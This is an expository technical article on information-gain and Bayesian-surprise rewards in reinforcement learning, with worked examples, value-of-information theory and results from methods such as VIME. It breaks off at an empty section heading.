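# Information-gain rewards in reinforcement learning and their effect on the external objective

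## Rewards, beliefs and information gain

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, the agent, learns by trial and error which actions bring reward. The designer of a task sets the reward, such as points in a game or a value of 1 when a robot reaches its goal. In many tasks, reward is so rare that the agent almost never finds it by trial and error. Since the early 1990s, researchers have therefore added a second reward, which the agent earns for learning about its surroundings. An information-gain reward is a version of this idea based on probability theory, and its size depends on how far an observation shifts the agent's beliefs. Such a reward can make a hard task learnable, but it also changes what the agent maximizes, although the designer wanted it to maximize only the original reward.

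### The task and its rewards

Most work in the field describes a task as a Markov decision process, the model that Aubret, Matignon and Hassas (2022), in *An information-theoretic perspective on intrinsic motivation in reinforcement learning*, use for their survey. At each step the agent is in a *state*, such as a position in a maze, and picks an *action*, such as a move north. The environment responds with a new state and a number, the reward. A *policy* is the agent's rule for choosing, and gives a probability for every action in every state. An *episode* is one run of the task from start to finish, after which the agent begins again. The *return* is the sum of an episode's rewards, in which a *discount factor* γ, a number between 0 and 1, shrinks the later ones:

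G = r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …

With γ = 0.99, a reward of 1 that arrives after 200 steps adds only 0.13 to the return at the start of the episode.

The *external reward*, which many papers call the extrinsic reward, is the reward that comes from the task itself. The *external objective* is the expected sum of external rewards, which the designer wants the agent to maximize.

An external reward is *sparse* if it is zero at almost every step. Aubret and colleagues use the video game Montezuma's Revenge as their typical case, because the agent scores only when it finds an object or reaches the exit of a room, both of which take a long sequence of specific moves. A *delayed* reward arrives many steps after the actions that led to it, so the agent has to work out which actions mattered. A *terminal* reward comes only when the episode ends, like the result of a chess game, which is also sparse and delayed.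 A factory controller's reward might be delayed but not sparse, if it receives some reward every minute for decisions it made the day before.

The simplest way for an agent to explore is to act at random now and then, which is adequate where rewards are frequent. But if the first reward requires one particular sequence of ten moves, with four options for each move, random choice finds that sequence only about once in a million attempts. Until then, the agent has no evidence that any policy is better than another. Linke, Ady and colleagues (2019) suggest in *Adapting Behavior via Intrinsic Reward* that acquiring skills or a model of the world in the meantime might bring more reward in the long run.

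A *bonus* is a reward that the designer adds to the external reward to guide learning. Papers also call it an intrinsic reward, an auxiliary reward or a pseudo-reward. Before adding it, the designer multiplies it by a *bonus weight*, η, so that the agent trains on

r′ = r + η × (information term)

and maximizes the expected discounted sum of r′. At η = 0 this is the external objective. At any other value it is a different objective, which may or may not have the same best policy.

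### Beliefs and changes of belief

The information term needs a belief to work on. A belief, in this literature, is a probability distribution over hypotheses: about how the environment responds to actions, for instance, or about where the goal is. The belief before an observation is the *prior* and the belief after it is the *posterior*. Bayes' rule connects them:

P(hypothesis | observation) = P(observation | hypothesis) × P(hypothesis) / P(observation)

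A hypothesis gains probability when it made the observation more likely than the agent's hypotheses did on average.

*Entropy* measures how uncertain a single belief is. It is the average of log₂(1/p) over the hypotheses, where p is the probability of each, and with logarithms to base 2 its unit is the bit. A belief split evenly between two hypotheses has an entropy of 1 bit, and certainty has an entropy of 0. The *Kullback-Leibler divergence* measures how far one belief lies from another:

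D(posterior ‖ prior) = Σ posterior × log₂(posterior / prior)

The KL divergence between two beliefs is zero when they are the same and positive otherwise. It is not symmetric, so swapping the beliefs can change its value. Many programs compute it with natural logarithms, which give a result in nats. The same divergence is about 1.44 times larger in bits, so a bonus weight that suits one unit is wrong for the other.

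Papers and programs often run together three quantities that these definitions keep apart:

- *Prediction error* measures how badly the agent's model predicted an observation. One common form is log₂(1/p), where p is the probability that the model gave to what happened; another is the squared distance between the predicted state and the actual one.
- *Bayesian surprise* is the divergence from the old belief to the new one, D(posterior ‖ prior), after an actual observation.
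- *Information gain* is the expected reduction in uncertainty from an observation that the agent has not yet made. It equals the expected Bayesian surprise.

The meaning of "information gain" varies between sources. Commenges (2015), in *Information Theory and Statistics*, and several papers on reinforcement learning use the term for the divergence after a single observation.

Prediction error differs from the other measures because an observation can be hard to predict without being informative. Itti and Baldi, in *Bayesian Surprise Attracts Human Attention*, describe an observation that is very improbable under each of two competing hypotheses. It gives almost no reason to prefer either one, so beliefs hardly change. Baldi (2002), in *A Computational Theory of Surprise*, gives the example of static on an untuned television. Each frame of "white snow" is nearly impossible to predict in detail.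 The first frames change the viewer's beliefs, since the viewer expected a programme. After a few seconds the viewer expects random pixels, so Bayesian surprise falls to zero while prediction error stays as high as before. An agent rewarded for prediction error can therefore keep watching the static, which researchers call the noisy-TV problem.

The order of events also differs. Barto, Mirolli and Baldassarre (2013), in *Novelty or Surprise?*, point out that in learning by error correction the error comes first and drives the change in the model, whereas Bayesian surprise results from the update.

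### A worked example in bits

Suppose an agent in a maze faces a door and assigns probability 0.9 to the door being locked. A sensor reports whether the door is locked or unlocked, and is right 80% of the time in either case.

If the sensor reads "unlocked", the probability of that reading was 0.1 × 0.8 + 0.9 × 0.2 = 0.26. Bayes' rule raises the belief that the door is unlocked to 0.08 / 0.26 = 0.308. The Bayesian surprise is

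0.308 × log₂(0.308 / 0.1) + 0.692 × log₂(0.692 / 0.9) = 0.237 bits.

The agent has learned something, yet it is less certain than before. The entropy of its belief has risen from 0.469 to 0.890 bits, because a split of 69 to 31 is closer to even than 90 to 10. The reading "locked" is more probable and confirms what the agent already believed, so it moves the belief only a little and lowers the entropy.

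| | Sensor reads "locked" | Sensor reads "unlocked" | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probability of the reading | 0.74 | 0.26 | |
| Belief that the door is unlocked, afterwards | 0.027 | 0.308 | 0.100 |
| Prediction error (bits) | 0.434 | 1.943 | 0.827 |
| Bayesian surprise (bits) | 0.058 | 0.237 | 0.105 |
| Entropy afterwards (bits) | 0.179 | 0.890 | 0.364 |
| Reduction in entropy (bits) | 0.290 | −0.421 | 0.105 |

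Surprise and entropy reduction both average 0.105 bits when we weight each reading by its probability, and this average is the information gain. The two can still differ on individual paths, and after "unlocked" they have opposite signs.

The agreement holds in general, and *Time-adaptive phase estimation* (2024) gives a short derivation. The divergence from prior to posterior equals a cross-entropy, which is the average of log₂(1/prior) weighted by the posterior, minus the entropy of the posterior. Over all possible readings the posteriors average back to the prior, as the belief row of the table shows, so the cross-entropy averages to the entropy of the prior. The expected divergence is therefore the entropy of the prior minus the expected entropy of the posterior. A single observation can still raise uncertainty. Commenges gives the example of a plane passenger who is almost sure of landing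 safely, then learns that an engine is on fire, which in the example makes the probability of a crash one half. The passenger's uncertainty rises from nearly zero to the maximum for a yes-or-no question. Averaged over both possible findings, fire or no fire, checking the engine still reduces uncertainty.

An agent whose bonus is the reduction in entropy would receive a penalty of 0.421 bits for the most instructive reading its sensor can give. A bonus based on Bayesian surprise is never negative, but the bonuses along one path do not add up to the reduction in uncertainty. After two "unlocked" readings in a row, the agent has received 0.573 bits, and it assigns probability 0.64 to unlocked and 0.36 to locked, with an entropy of 0.943 bits. Its total bonus exceeds its original uncertainty, although it is now less sure whether it can get through the door.

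The average of 0.105 uses the agent's own probabilities for the readings, so the two measures can differ on average when the agent learns from real experience. If the door is in fact locked, "unlocked" comes up 20% of the time, not 26%. Surprise then averages 0.094 bits and entropy reduction 0.147. If the door is unlocked, the averages are 0.201 and −0.279. The two measures have equal averages only if one weights the two cases 0.9 to 0.1, as the agent does. Aubret and colleagues warn that the literature is misleading about the difference between outcomes that an agent imagines from its own model and outcomes that it meets in the environment.

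Neither measure depends on whether a belief has moved toward the truth. If the door is locked, a false reading of "unlocked" still yields 0.237 bits of surprise. *Generalizing Information to the Evolution of Rational Belief* (Duersch and Catanach, 2019) shows the same thing with a program that classifies handwritten digits. The program moved from equal probabilities for all ten digits to 95% confidence that an image showed a zero. This shift was 3.02 bits by both the divergence and the entropy difference, whether the image was correctly labeled 0 or mistakenly labeled 3.

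The table also shows that the average prediction error, 0.827 bits, is the sum of the information gain, 0.105 bits, and the entropy of a sensor that errs one time in five, 0.722 bits. As the agent keeps reading the sensor, it becomes nearly certain about the door, so the information gain approaches zero and the average prediction error approaches 0.722 bits. With a broken sensor that is right half the time, every reading has a prediction error of 1 bit and a Bayesian surprise of zero.

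### From experimental design to deep reinforcement learning

Lindley (1956), in *On a Measure of the Information Provided by an Experiment*, applied Claude Shannon's theory of communication to the comparison and design of experiments. Lindley scored an experiment by the information it provides on average about an unknown parameter, given what the scientist knew before. The score is still in use, and *A decade of airborne electromagnetic surveying Lake Menindee (Australia)* (2026) expresses it as the expected divergence from prior to posterior. Lindley meant it for experiments whose object is "not to reach decisions but rather to gain knowledge about the world". That restriction is easy to forget when the measure is used as a bonus in a task that consists of decisions. The value of information is a separate quantity, defined as how much a piece of knowledge raises the external return that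 an agent can achieve.

MacKay (1992), in *Information-based objective functions for active data selection*, used measures of this kind to let a learning program choose its own data. The measures all assume that the set of hypotheses is correct, which MacKay thought might be their main weakness. Information-gain rewards have the same weakness, since an agent can only be uncertain among hypotheses that its model contains.

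*Reinforcement Driven Information Acquisition in Non-Deterministic Environments* (Storck, Hochreiter and Schmidhuber, 1995) brought information-gain rewards to reinforcement learning. The agent counted which state followed each action in each state, and estimated the transition probabilities from the counts. After every step it measured how much the estimates had changed, using the absolute difference in probabilities, the difference in entropy or the Kullback-Leibler divergence. The agent received the size of the change as its reward, with no external reward, and learned from it by Q-learning, a standard algorithm that estimates the long-run return of each action.

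In the larger of Storck and colleagues' two test environments, 99 of 100 states behaved predictably, and in the hundredth every action led to a random state. The agent learned to head for the hundredth state from everywhere else. The true transition probabilities had a total entropy of 460.5 nats. To build a model with an entropy of 459.0 nats, the agent needed 26 million steps, and random exploration needed 1.6 billion. The margin is large, but nearly everything worth learning was in one state, and the agent was compared only with random exploration. Little and Sommer (2013), in *Learning and exploration in action-perception loops*, later ran Q-learning on the same kind of reward in mazes and other artificial worlds, and found that it generally learned the environment more slowly than random action did. Agents that computed the *expected* gain of each action in advance, and planned several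 steps ahead to collect it, did best overall. A reward for past gain leads an agent back to where it has already learned, and by the time Q-learning has adjusted to the reward, there may be little left to learn there.

The name "Bayesian surprise" came later. Baldi first measured the divergence from posterior to prior, and Itti and Baldi then reversed the direction, giving the form now usual. To study human attention, Itti and Baldi tracked the eyes of eight people watching video clips, and found that 72% of gaze shifts went to places more surprising than average. Barto and colleagues recognized that Storck's group had already used the same quantity as a reward.

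Tables of counts do not scale to camera images or robot joints. *VIME* (Houthooft, Chen and colleagues, 2016) replaced the table with a neural network that keeps a probability distribution over its weights. Its reward is r + η × (information term), where the information term is the divergence between the distributions before and after an update. In *On Efficient Bayesian Exploration in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Caron, Hicks and Mavroudis (2025) credit VIME as the first method to use such a bonus in this way, but take their definitions from Lindley and from Itti and Baldi.

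### Temporary and lasting distortion

An agent that maximizes the combined reward may give up external reward to collect the bonus. *Temporary distortion* lowers external reward while the agent learns, and *lasting distortion* remains in the final policy. A designer can often accept temporary distortion, since all exploration gives up something and the knowledge gained may lead to more external reward later. Lasting distortion means the finished agent is good at a somewhat different task from the one the designer set.

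In the door example, the same bonus with the same weight can cause either a limited loss of external reward or one that keeps growing, even if the agent reasons perfectly. Suppose that the lock has no bearing on the task, that each sensor reading reduces external reward by 0.05, and that η = 1. The first reading has an expected bonus of 0.105, so the agent takes it. If the door stays as it is from one episode to the next, the expected total of the bonuses can't exceed the initial entropy of 0.469 bits. Ignoring discounting, an agent that plans perfectly gives up no more external reward than the bonus it expects in return, so its expected loss over all of training is at most 0.469. If someone instead resets the lock at random before every episode, with the same odds as before, the uncertainty returns each time. The agent then takes at least one reading per episode and loses at least 0.05 of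 external reward each time, for as long as it runs.

When the unknown stays fixed, the bonus declines fairly quickly. Baldi calculated for simple models that the surprise from each new observation shrinks in proportion to 1/N after N observations. Real learning programs only approximate this. Linke and colleagues compared 14 bonuses on artificial prediction problems. They found that bonuses based on the amount of learning, including Bayesian surprise, were reliable when each learner slowed its own updates once progress was impossible. A learner that keeps adjusting to noise continues to generate a bonus. A temporary distortion can also become lasting if training stops before the bonus has faded.

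Storck and colleagues warned that one can always design environments where curiosity may "kill the cat". They referred to further experiments in which exploration sped up the pursuit of external reward in one environment and slowed it down in another, and left the best way to combine exploration with that pursuit as an open problem. Some bonuses avoid lasting distortion by construction. For example, potential-based shaping, which adds to the reward the discounted change in a score assigned to each state, leaves the best policy unchanged under stated conditions. With other bonuses, the combined reward can hide a loss of external reward because it includes the bonus. Houthooft and colleagues therefore plotted the external return alone over the course of training. Comparing this plot with that of an agent trained without a bonus shows whether the distortion is temporary, in which case the agent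 starts slowly but catches up, or lasting, in which case it stays behind.

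## When information is worth something to the task

Some tasks need no bonus, because what the agent learns already increases its external reward. Suppose an agent faces two doors. One hides a prize of 10, the other hides nothing, and each door is equally likely to hide the prize. The agent can open one door or take a guaranteed reward of 6. Before it decides, it may make one inspection, which subtracts 1 from its reward. Inspection A reveals which door hides the prize, which is 1 bit of information. Inspection B reveals a number with 256 equally likely values, which is 8 bits, but the number is unrelated to the doors.

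Without an inspection, the agent should take the safe option, worth 6, since a door chosen at random yields only 5 on average. After inspection A, it opens the right door and ends with 10 − 1 = 9. After inspection B, it knows no more about the doors than before, so it takes the safe option and ends with 6 − 1 = 5. An agent that compares these three totals chooses A, even without a separate reward for information.

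### Planning that includes learning

A *Bayes-adaptive decision process* extends this comparison to any task. It is a Markov decision process whose state includes everything the agent has observed. Lidayan, Dennis and Russell (2025), in *BAMDP Shaping*, write the state as ⟨s, h⟩, where s is the physical state and h is the history of states, actions and rewards so far. The agent begins with a prior over the environments it might be in, and Bayes' rule turns each history into a posterior. The best achievable return from a state is then

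V\*(s, h) = max over actions of E[r + γV\*(s′, h′)]

where r is the external reward, the expectation uses the posterior, and h′ is the history after the new observation. Since V\* on the right depends on h′, the calculation includes the use that the agent will make of what it is about to learn. The optimal policy maximizes the expected external return over the agent's whole life, including the time it spends learning. It explores whenever the expected gain exceeds the cost, and at no other time, so a bonus has nothing to add.

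Lidayan and colleagues give the example of a caterpillar that hatches on an edible weed. With probability 0.1, a nearby bush has better food, but looking takes energy. If later rewards count nearly as much as immediate ones, the caterpillar should look, because it can stay if the bush is good and otherwise return to the weed permanently. If the discount factor is low, it should eat the weed and never find out about the bush. An optimal learner may thus settle on a policy that is not the best for its actual surroundings. Theorists usually demand algorithms that are guaranteed to find the best policy eventually, but in the first version of the paper, Lidayan, Dennis and Russell (2024) remarked that such algorithms "may well be over-exploring". In the two-door example, if inspection A reduced the reward by 5, the agent would do better to take the safe 6 and never learn where the prize was.

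Exact planning is possible only in small tasks because the number of histories grows so quickly. With four actions per step and two possible outcomes for each, ten steps allow 8¹⁰ histories, more than a billion. The resulting plan is also only as good as the prior, since an agent that is wrongly certain the bush is bare will never look.

### The price of a piece of information

Ronald Howard worked out how to price information in 1966, in a paper that Howard and Matheson (1984) reprint in *Readings on the Principles and Applications of Decision Analysis*. Howard thought that Shannon's measure was unsuited to decisions because it ignores consequences. If losing all one's money on the stock market and eating whale steak for supper are equally probable, news of either carries the same number of bits. Howard instead imagined a clairvoyant who reveals an unknown quantity before the decision, and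 asked how much the decision maker should pay:

value of information = expected return with the answer − expected return without it

For inspection A, this value is 10 − 6 = 4, so the inspection is worthwhile at any cost below 4. For inspection B, it is 6 − 6 = 0. The value also depends on the alternatives. If the safe option yielded 9.5, inspection A would still provide 1 bit, but that bit would be worth 0.5, less than the inspection's cost.

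Howard's example is a company bidding for a contract that goes to the lowest bidder. The company's cost of doing the work is equally likely to be anywhere from 0 to 1, and the lowest rival bid anywhere from 0 to 2. Its best bid is 1.25, for an expected profit of 27/96. Knowing its cost would raise that profit by 1/96. Knowing the lowest rival bid would raise it by 27/96, because the company could bid just below the rival or stay out. Measured to the same precision, the rival bid has only one more bit of uncertainty than the cost, yet knowing it is worth 27 times as much. Knowing both is worth 29/96, which is more than the sum of the two separate values, even though the bits of information do add up because the two quantities are independent.

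Howard's definition covers a single decision. Lidayan and colleagues extend the idea to a whole course of learning by splitting V\* into two parts, where h₀ is the history before the agent has observed anything:

value of information = V\*(s, h) − V\*(s, h₀)

value of opportunity = V\*(s, h₀)

The *value of opportunity* is what the agent's physical position would be worth if it had learned nothing. Just after inspection A, the best achievable return is 10. An agent without the finding would take the safe option and get 6, so 6 is value of opportunity and the remaining 4 is value of information. After inspection B, the value of opportunity is also 6 and the value of information is 0.

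By this formula, a particular finding can have a negative value. For example, a caterpillar that finds the bush bare expects less food than it did on arrival. But the expected value of a free observation, calculated before looking, is never negative for an optimal planner, because the planner could ignore what it observes. In *Value of Information and Reward Specification in Active Inference and POMDPs*, Wei (2024) proves a version of this for sequences of decisions by comparing an agent that plans to use its future observations with one that plans as if it would make none.

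Under this split, a bonus for moving closer to a known goal signals the value of opportunity, while a bonus for information gain signals the value of information. Lidayan and colleagues consider information gain a good signal if everything the agent can learn about its environment helps it earn reward, but say it may distract the agent if much of that information is irrelevant.

### Why common algorithms need a substitute

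Many widely used algorithms ignore the value of information. Lidayan and colleagues describe Q-learning and policy-gradient methods (which adjust a policy directly toward higher return) as approximately *certainty-equivalent*. A certainty-equivalent algorithm looks for the policy with the highest expected return under its current beliefs, as if it would follow that policy forever. It will actually change the policy as it learns, but its estimates leave out the benefit of doing so.

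A certainty-equivalent agent never inspects the doors. The best fixed plan after inspection A is to take the safe option whatever the result, so the agent values A at 6 − 1 = 5. It also values B at 5, so it takes the safe option immediately for 6.

A bonus can make up for the omission. If A is the only inspection available, a bonus of η per bit raises its estimated value to 5 + η, and any η above 1 leads the agent to inspect. The agent then revises its plan, opens the right door and earns 9. But if B is also available, its estimated value is 5 + 8η, so the agent prefers B to A at every positive η, even though B is the wrong place to explore.

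Dearden, Friedman and Andre (2013), in *Model based Bayesian Exploration*, a paper first presented in 1999, estimate the value of information directly instead of counting bits. Their agent keeps a probability distribution over q(a), the long-run return of each action a in the current state. Let a₁ be the action with the highest expected return and a₂ the runner-up. If the agent learned that the true return of an action is x, its choice would change in only two cases:

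- The action is not a₁, and x is higher than E[q(a₁)]. The agent switches to it and gains x − E[q(a₁)].
- The action is a₁, and x is lower than E[q(a₂)]. The agent switches to a₂ and gains E[q(a₂)] − x.

The value of perfect information, VPI(a), is the average gain over all possible values of x. The agent takes the action with the highest E[q(a)] + VPI(a). VPI(a) is in units of external reward, so it needs no bonus weight, and it falls toward zero as the agent becomes confident about the returns.

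Dearden and colleagues estimated these quantities by drawing possible environments from the agent's posterior and solving each one. They tested the method in two small mazes, with 18 and 56 states, where the agent earned 1 for carrying a flag to the goal and lost 10 for entering a trap. In the smaller maze, their agents earned more than prioritized sweeping, an established method that learns a single model, unless they used very few samples. The agents stopped visiting the trap after a few visits. They were still uncertain about it, but had enough evidence that it was probably bad, so learning more had little value. An information-gain bonus would still have rewarded further visits. The evidence is limited to these mazes and averages of ten runs. The most accurate version also took about ten times as much computation as a rougher approximation.

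VPI is an approximation that considers one action at a time and looks only at the next choice. For opening the first of the two doors, it gives 0.5 × (10 − 6) = 2. But knowing what is behind that door is worth 4, because if the prize isn't there, it must be behind the other door. Dearden and colleagues point out that computing the full value would require planning over beliefs, which is the Bayes-adaptive problem.

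### What a bonus does to a good planner

Now suppose that the agent plans perfectly, but for the combined reward, with a bonus of η for every bit that an inspection reveals.

| | Inspection A | Inspection B | No inspection |
|---|---|---|---|
| External return | 9 | 5 | 6 |
| Information gain (bits) | 1 | 8 | 0 |
| Value of information, before cost | 4 | 0 | 0 |
| Combined return, η = 0.1 | 9.1 | 5.8 | 6 |
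| Combined return, η = 0.5 | 9.5 | 9 | 6 |
| Combined return, η = 1 | 10 | 13 | 6 |

Inspection B has a higher combined return than A when 5 + 8η exceeds 9 + η, or when η is above 4/7 (about 0.57). At η = 1, choosing B over A raises the agent's combined return by 3 units but lowers its external return by 4. If the irrelevant number changes before every episode, the agent loses those 4 units every time.

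A weight below 4/7 neither helps nor harms here, because the agent still chooses A, as it would without a bonus. The threshold also depends on how much irrelevant information is available, so the designer cannot find a safe weight from the external rewards alone. If the number had 16 bits instead of 8, the agent would choose B at any η above 4/15, or about 0.27.

### Learning to explore from external reward

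An agent can also learn to explore without a bonus and without planning over beliefs. Suppose the two-door task repeats many times, with the prize placed at random each time, and the agent remembers the result of an inspection until it chooses. Then "make inspection A and open the door it indicates" is an ordinary sequence of actions that yields an average reward of 9, and Q-learning can discover it by trial and error. Certainty-equivalent algorithms undervalue what they will learn through later policy updates, but the remembered inspection result is part of the agent's state, so a single fixed policy can use it.

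Meta-reinforcement learning trains an agent across many versions of a task so that it adapts quickly to a new one. Rentschler and Roberts (2025), in *Exploitation Is All You Need... for Exploration*, tested whether this training produces exploration without a bonus. They fine-tuned a language model with 3 billion parameters to estimate the value of each action from its recent history of actions, observations and rewards. One task was a three-armed bandit, a game with three options that give a reward with different unknown probabilities. These probabilities changed after a random number of episodes. When they lasted 30 episodes on average, the agent scored 0.70 on a scale where random choice scores 0 and a player who knows the best option scores 1. Thompson sampling scored 0.61. It is a standard exploration method that randomly draws a plausible reward probability for each option, given the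 results so far, and picks the option with the highest draw.

The agent stopped exploring when it could not benefit from doing so. When the probabilities changed after every episode, it scored 0.04, which is indistinguishable from random choice. It scored −0.05 when its memory was cut from 1,024 tokens (the small units in which the model reads its history) to 32. In a grid where the agent had to find a goal and avoid holes, it scored 0.67 with the full memory and 0.12 with a quarter of it.

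Rentschler and Roberts also expected that the agent would need to value rewards from later episodes, because exploration increases those rewards. When they trained it to value only rewards from the current episode, the grid score fell to 0.41, but the bandit score hardly changed. They suggest that the agent's value estimates vary with the chance details of its history, making its choices resemble Thompson sampling. Some of the apparent exploration may therefore be useful randomness rather than a deliberate attempt to learn.

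These agents learned from data generated by random actions, in tasks where such actions sometimes earn a reward. They learned from the external reward how to explore a new grid, but only after random actions had found the goal in other grids. When random actions almost never earn a reward, the method has almost nothing to learn from. *MetaCURE* (2020) addresses sparse rewards in meta-reinforcement learning by adding a bonus for information about which task the agent is in.

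### Active inference and the exchange rate

Supporters of active inference, a theory of behaviour that comes from neuroscience, reject the idea that information matters only as a means to reward. In this theory, an agent chooses actions that minimize *expected free energy*, which in its most common form is

expected free energy = −E[ln P̃(o)] − information gain

Here o stands for future observations, and P̃ is a probability distribution that assigns higher probability to the observations the agent prefers. The information gain is about the hidden state of the world. Friston, Da Costa and colleagues (2020), in *Sophisticated Inference*, say that this places information gain "on the same footing as reward". They acknowledge that the agent will seek more information than its task requires, and regard this as an account of curiosity.

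Friston and colleagues illustrate the theory with a three-armed game. One side arm raises the player's winnings and the other lowers them, but the player does not know which is which and cannot switch after choosing one. The middle arm shows which side arm pays and does not affect winnings. If the side arms pay +1 and −1, a player who pulls the middle arm and then the winning side arm can expect 1, whereas a player who guesses can expect 0. A Bayes-adaptive planner would therefore pull the middle arm for the external reward alone. Friston and colleagues argue that the game confounds agents based on Bayesian decision theory because every sequence of moves has the same expected payoff, but that is true only of sequences fixed in advance.

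*Understanding the origin of information-seeking exploration in probabilistic objectives for control* (Millidge, Seth and Buckley, 2021) offers a stronger justification by deriving the information term from a different goal. An agent that maximizes reward tries to make its preferred observations as likely as possible. It could instead try to make the whole distribution of its future observations match its preferred distribution, P̃. If P̃ is broad, matching it requires varied observations, and part of that variety is information about hidden states. Millidge and colleagues concede that this goal reduces reward in simple, unchanging bandits. Suppose one option pays off 90% of the time and another 10%. A player who matches these probabilities chooses the first option 90% of the time and wins 82% of rounds, while a player who always chooses it wins 90%. Millidge and colleagues suggest that the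 extra exploration may make up for such losses in complex, changing environments.

This argument may explain human or animal behaviour, since people often do match probabilities. It gives little help to a designer whose objective is the expected sum of external rewards, because that objective contains no distribution to match. Wei shows what happens if the designer builds P̃ from the rewards, by making each observation's preferred probability proportional to exp(λ × reward). The agent then maximizes

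reward + (1/λ) × information gain

so 1/λ is a bonus weight, and the agent may be distracted if λ is too low. For an agent that plans how to use its findings, inspection B beats A when λ is below 7 ln 2 / 4, or about 1.21, with information measured in nats. At that value, each extra unit of reward makes an observation about 3.4 times as preferred. The two-door task specifies payments of 10 and 6 and a cost of 1, but says nothing about such ratios. Expressing rewards and information in the same units does not remove the need to justify the exchange rate between them.

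Wei finds a role for the information term in standard active inference, which plans as if future observations would not change the agent's beliefs and therefore omits the value of information, much as certainty-equivalent algorithms do. Adding the term lowers the upper limit on how far such a planner can fall short of the Bayes-optimal policy, under assumptions that include a gain of at least 2 nats of information at every step, nearly three times what inspection A provides. The sophisticated version that Friston and colleagues propose plans with the beliefs the agent will hold after future observations, so it adds the information term to a calculation that was already complete. *Reward Maximisation through Discrete Active Inference* (2020) reaches a compatible result. As λ grows without limit and the information term loses its influence, the sophisticated version maximizes reward over any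 finite number of steps if its inferences are exact, but the standard version is guaranteed to do so only one step ahead.

### When to use no bonus

A sensible first step is to train without a bonus, which is unnecessary if the agent finds external reward often enough to keep improving. A bonus is also unnecessary if the task is small enough for planning over beliefs, or if the agent trains on many versions of the task, remembers what it observes and sometimes reaches a reward by chance. Otherwise, a bonus can stand in for the missing value of information, provided that most of what the agent can learn is useful for earning external reward.

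## Measuring information gain in practice

A designer who adds a bonus must choose what the agent should gain information about and how to estimate the gain. The agent at the locked door could calculate its information gain exactly because it had only two hypotheses. A neural network that predicts a robot's movements has thousands of weights, and every combination of their values is a separate hypothesis. Bayes' rule defines a posterior over these combinations, but it is impractical to calculate exactly, so deep reinforcement learning uses estimates.

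### Dynamics, rewards or values

An agent can be uncertain about the environment's *dynamics* (which state follows each action), about the external rewards, or about its own *value estimates*, which predict the return from each state. In the two-door task, the bonus covered everything an inspection might reveal, so it could lead the agent to the irrelevant number. A bonus only for information about the prize's location would never favour inspection B.

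Most deep-learning methods measure information about the dynamics. Every step supplies a new state to test a prediction against, even when the external reward is always zero. When rewards are sparse, a reward model has only a long run of zeros to learn from, and may soon predict confidently that every state's reward is zero. Value estimates have the same weakness because they depend on rewards. However, an agent can learn much about the dynamics that is useless for its task.

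In *Information Maximizing Exploration with a Latent Dynamics Model*, Barron, Ben Amor and Obst (2018) compared information about dynamics with information about values when the value estimate is a linear function of the features that a Bayesian model predicts. In all the examples they sampled, a new transition changed the belief about the value no more than it changed the belief about the model. They could not prove this in general, but it follows from the data-processing inequality, a standard theorem by which beliefs about a function of a quantity can't diverge more than beliefs about the quantity itself. The predicted value is a function of the model's parameters, so a bonus for information about values rewards only part of the information about the model. Barron and colleagues describe it as a weaker incentive. Leaving out the other information might help if it has no bearing on the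 return, but they did not train an agent with such a bonus.

### How VIME computes its bonus

VIME estimates information about the dynamics from a belief over all the weights of a network. Houthooft and colleagues train a *Bayesian neural network* to predict the next state from the current state and action. For each weight, this network stores a mean μ and a standard deviation σ instead of a single number. These describe a Gaussian (bell-shaped) belief about the weight. The whole belief, q, treats the weights as independent.

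To fit q, VIME uses *variational inference*, which replaces the exact posterior with a close distribution of a simpler kind. The program adjusts every μ and σ to maximize

average over q of ln P(data | weights) − D(q ‖ prior)

The first term favours weights that predict the data well, and the second keeps q near the prior. After each round of experience, the program improves q using random samples from a store of recent transitions, which holds 100,000 in most tasks.

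The bonus requires a separate calculation for every transition. Starting from the current q, the program takes one optimization step toward the belief q′ that minimizes

D(q′ ‖ q) − average over q′ of ln P(observed next state | weights)

and measures how far the belief moved. It then discards the step, because the model itself learns only from the random samples. The step divides the gradient by the curvature of the divergence, so uncertain weights move further than confident ones.

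The divergence between two Gaussian beliefs has an exact formula. If primes mark the new values,

D(q′ ‖ q) = ½ Σ [(σ′/σ)² − 1 − 2 ln(σ′/σ) + (μ′ − μ)²/σ²]

where the sum runs over all the weights. A weight whose mean moves from 0.5 to 0.6, while σ stays at 0.2, contributes ½ × (0.1/0.2)² = 0.125 nats. For a single small step there is a shortcut, in which the means contribute about

½λ² Σ σ²g²

Here λ is the step size and g is the slope of the prediction loss with respect to the weight's mean. The bonus is large when the model predicted a transition badly (large g) and the weights responsible are still uncertain (large σ). On pure noise, g stays large indefinitely, so the bonus shrinks only as fast as the σ values do.

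Finally, the program divides the divergence by a running median, which is the average of the median divergences of recent trajectories, and adds the result to the external reward:

r′ = r + η × D(q′ ‖ q) / running median

The division cancels the arbitrary factor λ², which was 0.0001 in the experiments. The information term is also no longer in bits or nats, so a value of 2 means that a transition gave the model twice as much information as a typical recent one.

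### VIME's results

Houthooft and colleagues tested VIME in simulated control tasks, mainly with TRPO, a policy-gradient algorithm that limits the size of each policy change. In three tasks with sparse rewards, the agent received a reward of 1 only for driving a car out of a valley (MountainCar), swinging a pole upright, or moving a simulated cheetah more than five units forward. They ran each method with ten random seeds. TRPO almost never reached a goal when it explored only by adding random noise to its actions, and a bonus for squared prediction error also performed poorly. VIME reached the goal in most cases. It also made progress in SwimmerGather, where a two-link robot has to learn to swim before it can collect apples and avoid bombs.

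In tasks with frequent rewards, VIME usually sped up learning, but in CartPole, where the agent balances a pole, better exploration was unnecessary. Houthooft and colleagues also varied η, the weight on the information-gain reward, in MountainCar. When η was very low, the agent performed the same as with action noise alone, and when it was very high, the agent explored at the expense of external reward. A wide range in between worked well with all three learning algorithms they tried. This is only modest evidence that η is easy to choose, because MountainCar offers little to learn that could distract the agent.

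These results show that a bonus can solve sparse-reward tasks, but they are weaker evidence for information gain in particular. Achiam and Sastry (2017), in *Surprise-Based Intrinsic Motivation for Deep Reinforcement Learning*, ran the sparse tasks with a bonus from an untrained model, effectively a random bonus. It solved MountainCar but failed in most of the other tasks. They also tried a bonus for *surprisal*, the logarithmic form of prediction error. Compared with VIME's published results, surprisal learned the cheetah task faster, did worse at swinging up the pole, and reached about the same median score in SwimmerGather, though VIME's curve for that task covered only two runs. Surprisal added about a third as much computing time as VIME. These control tasks have no randomness in their dynamics, so prediction error was high only where there was something to learn.

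Barron and colleagues reduced VIME's computation differently, by predicting the features of the agent's value network instead of the raw state. This roughly halved the number of multiplications for a simulated walking robot. Over three runs per task, their version generally learned slightly faster than the original. In a task with a four-legged robot and frequent rewards, both versions did marginally worse than an agent trained without a bonus.

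### Disagreement within an ensemble

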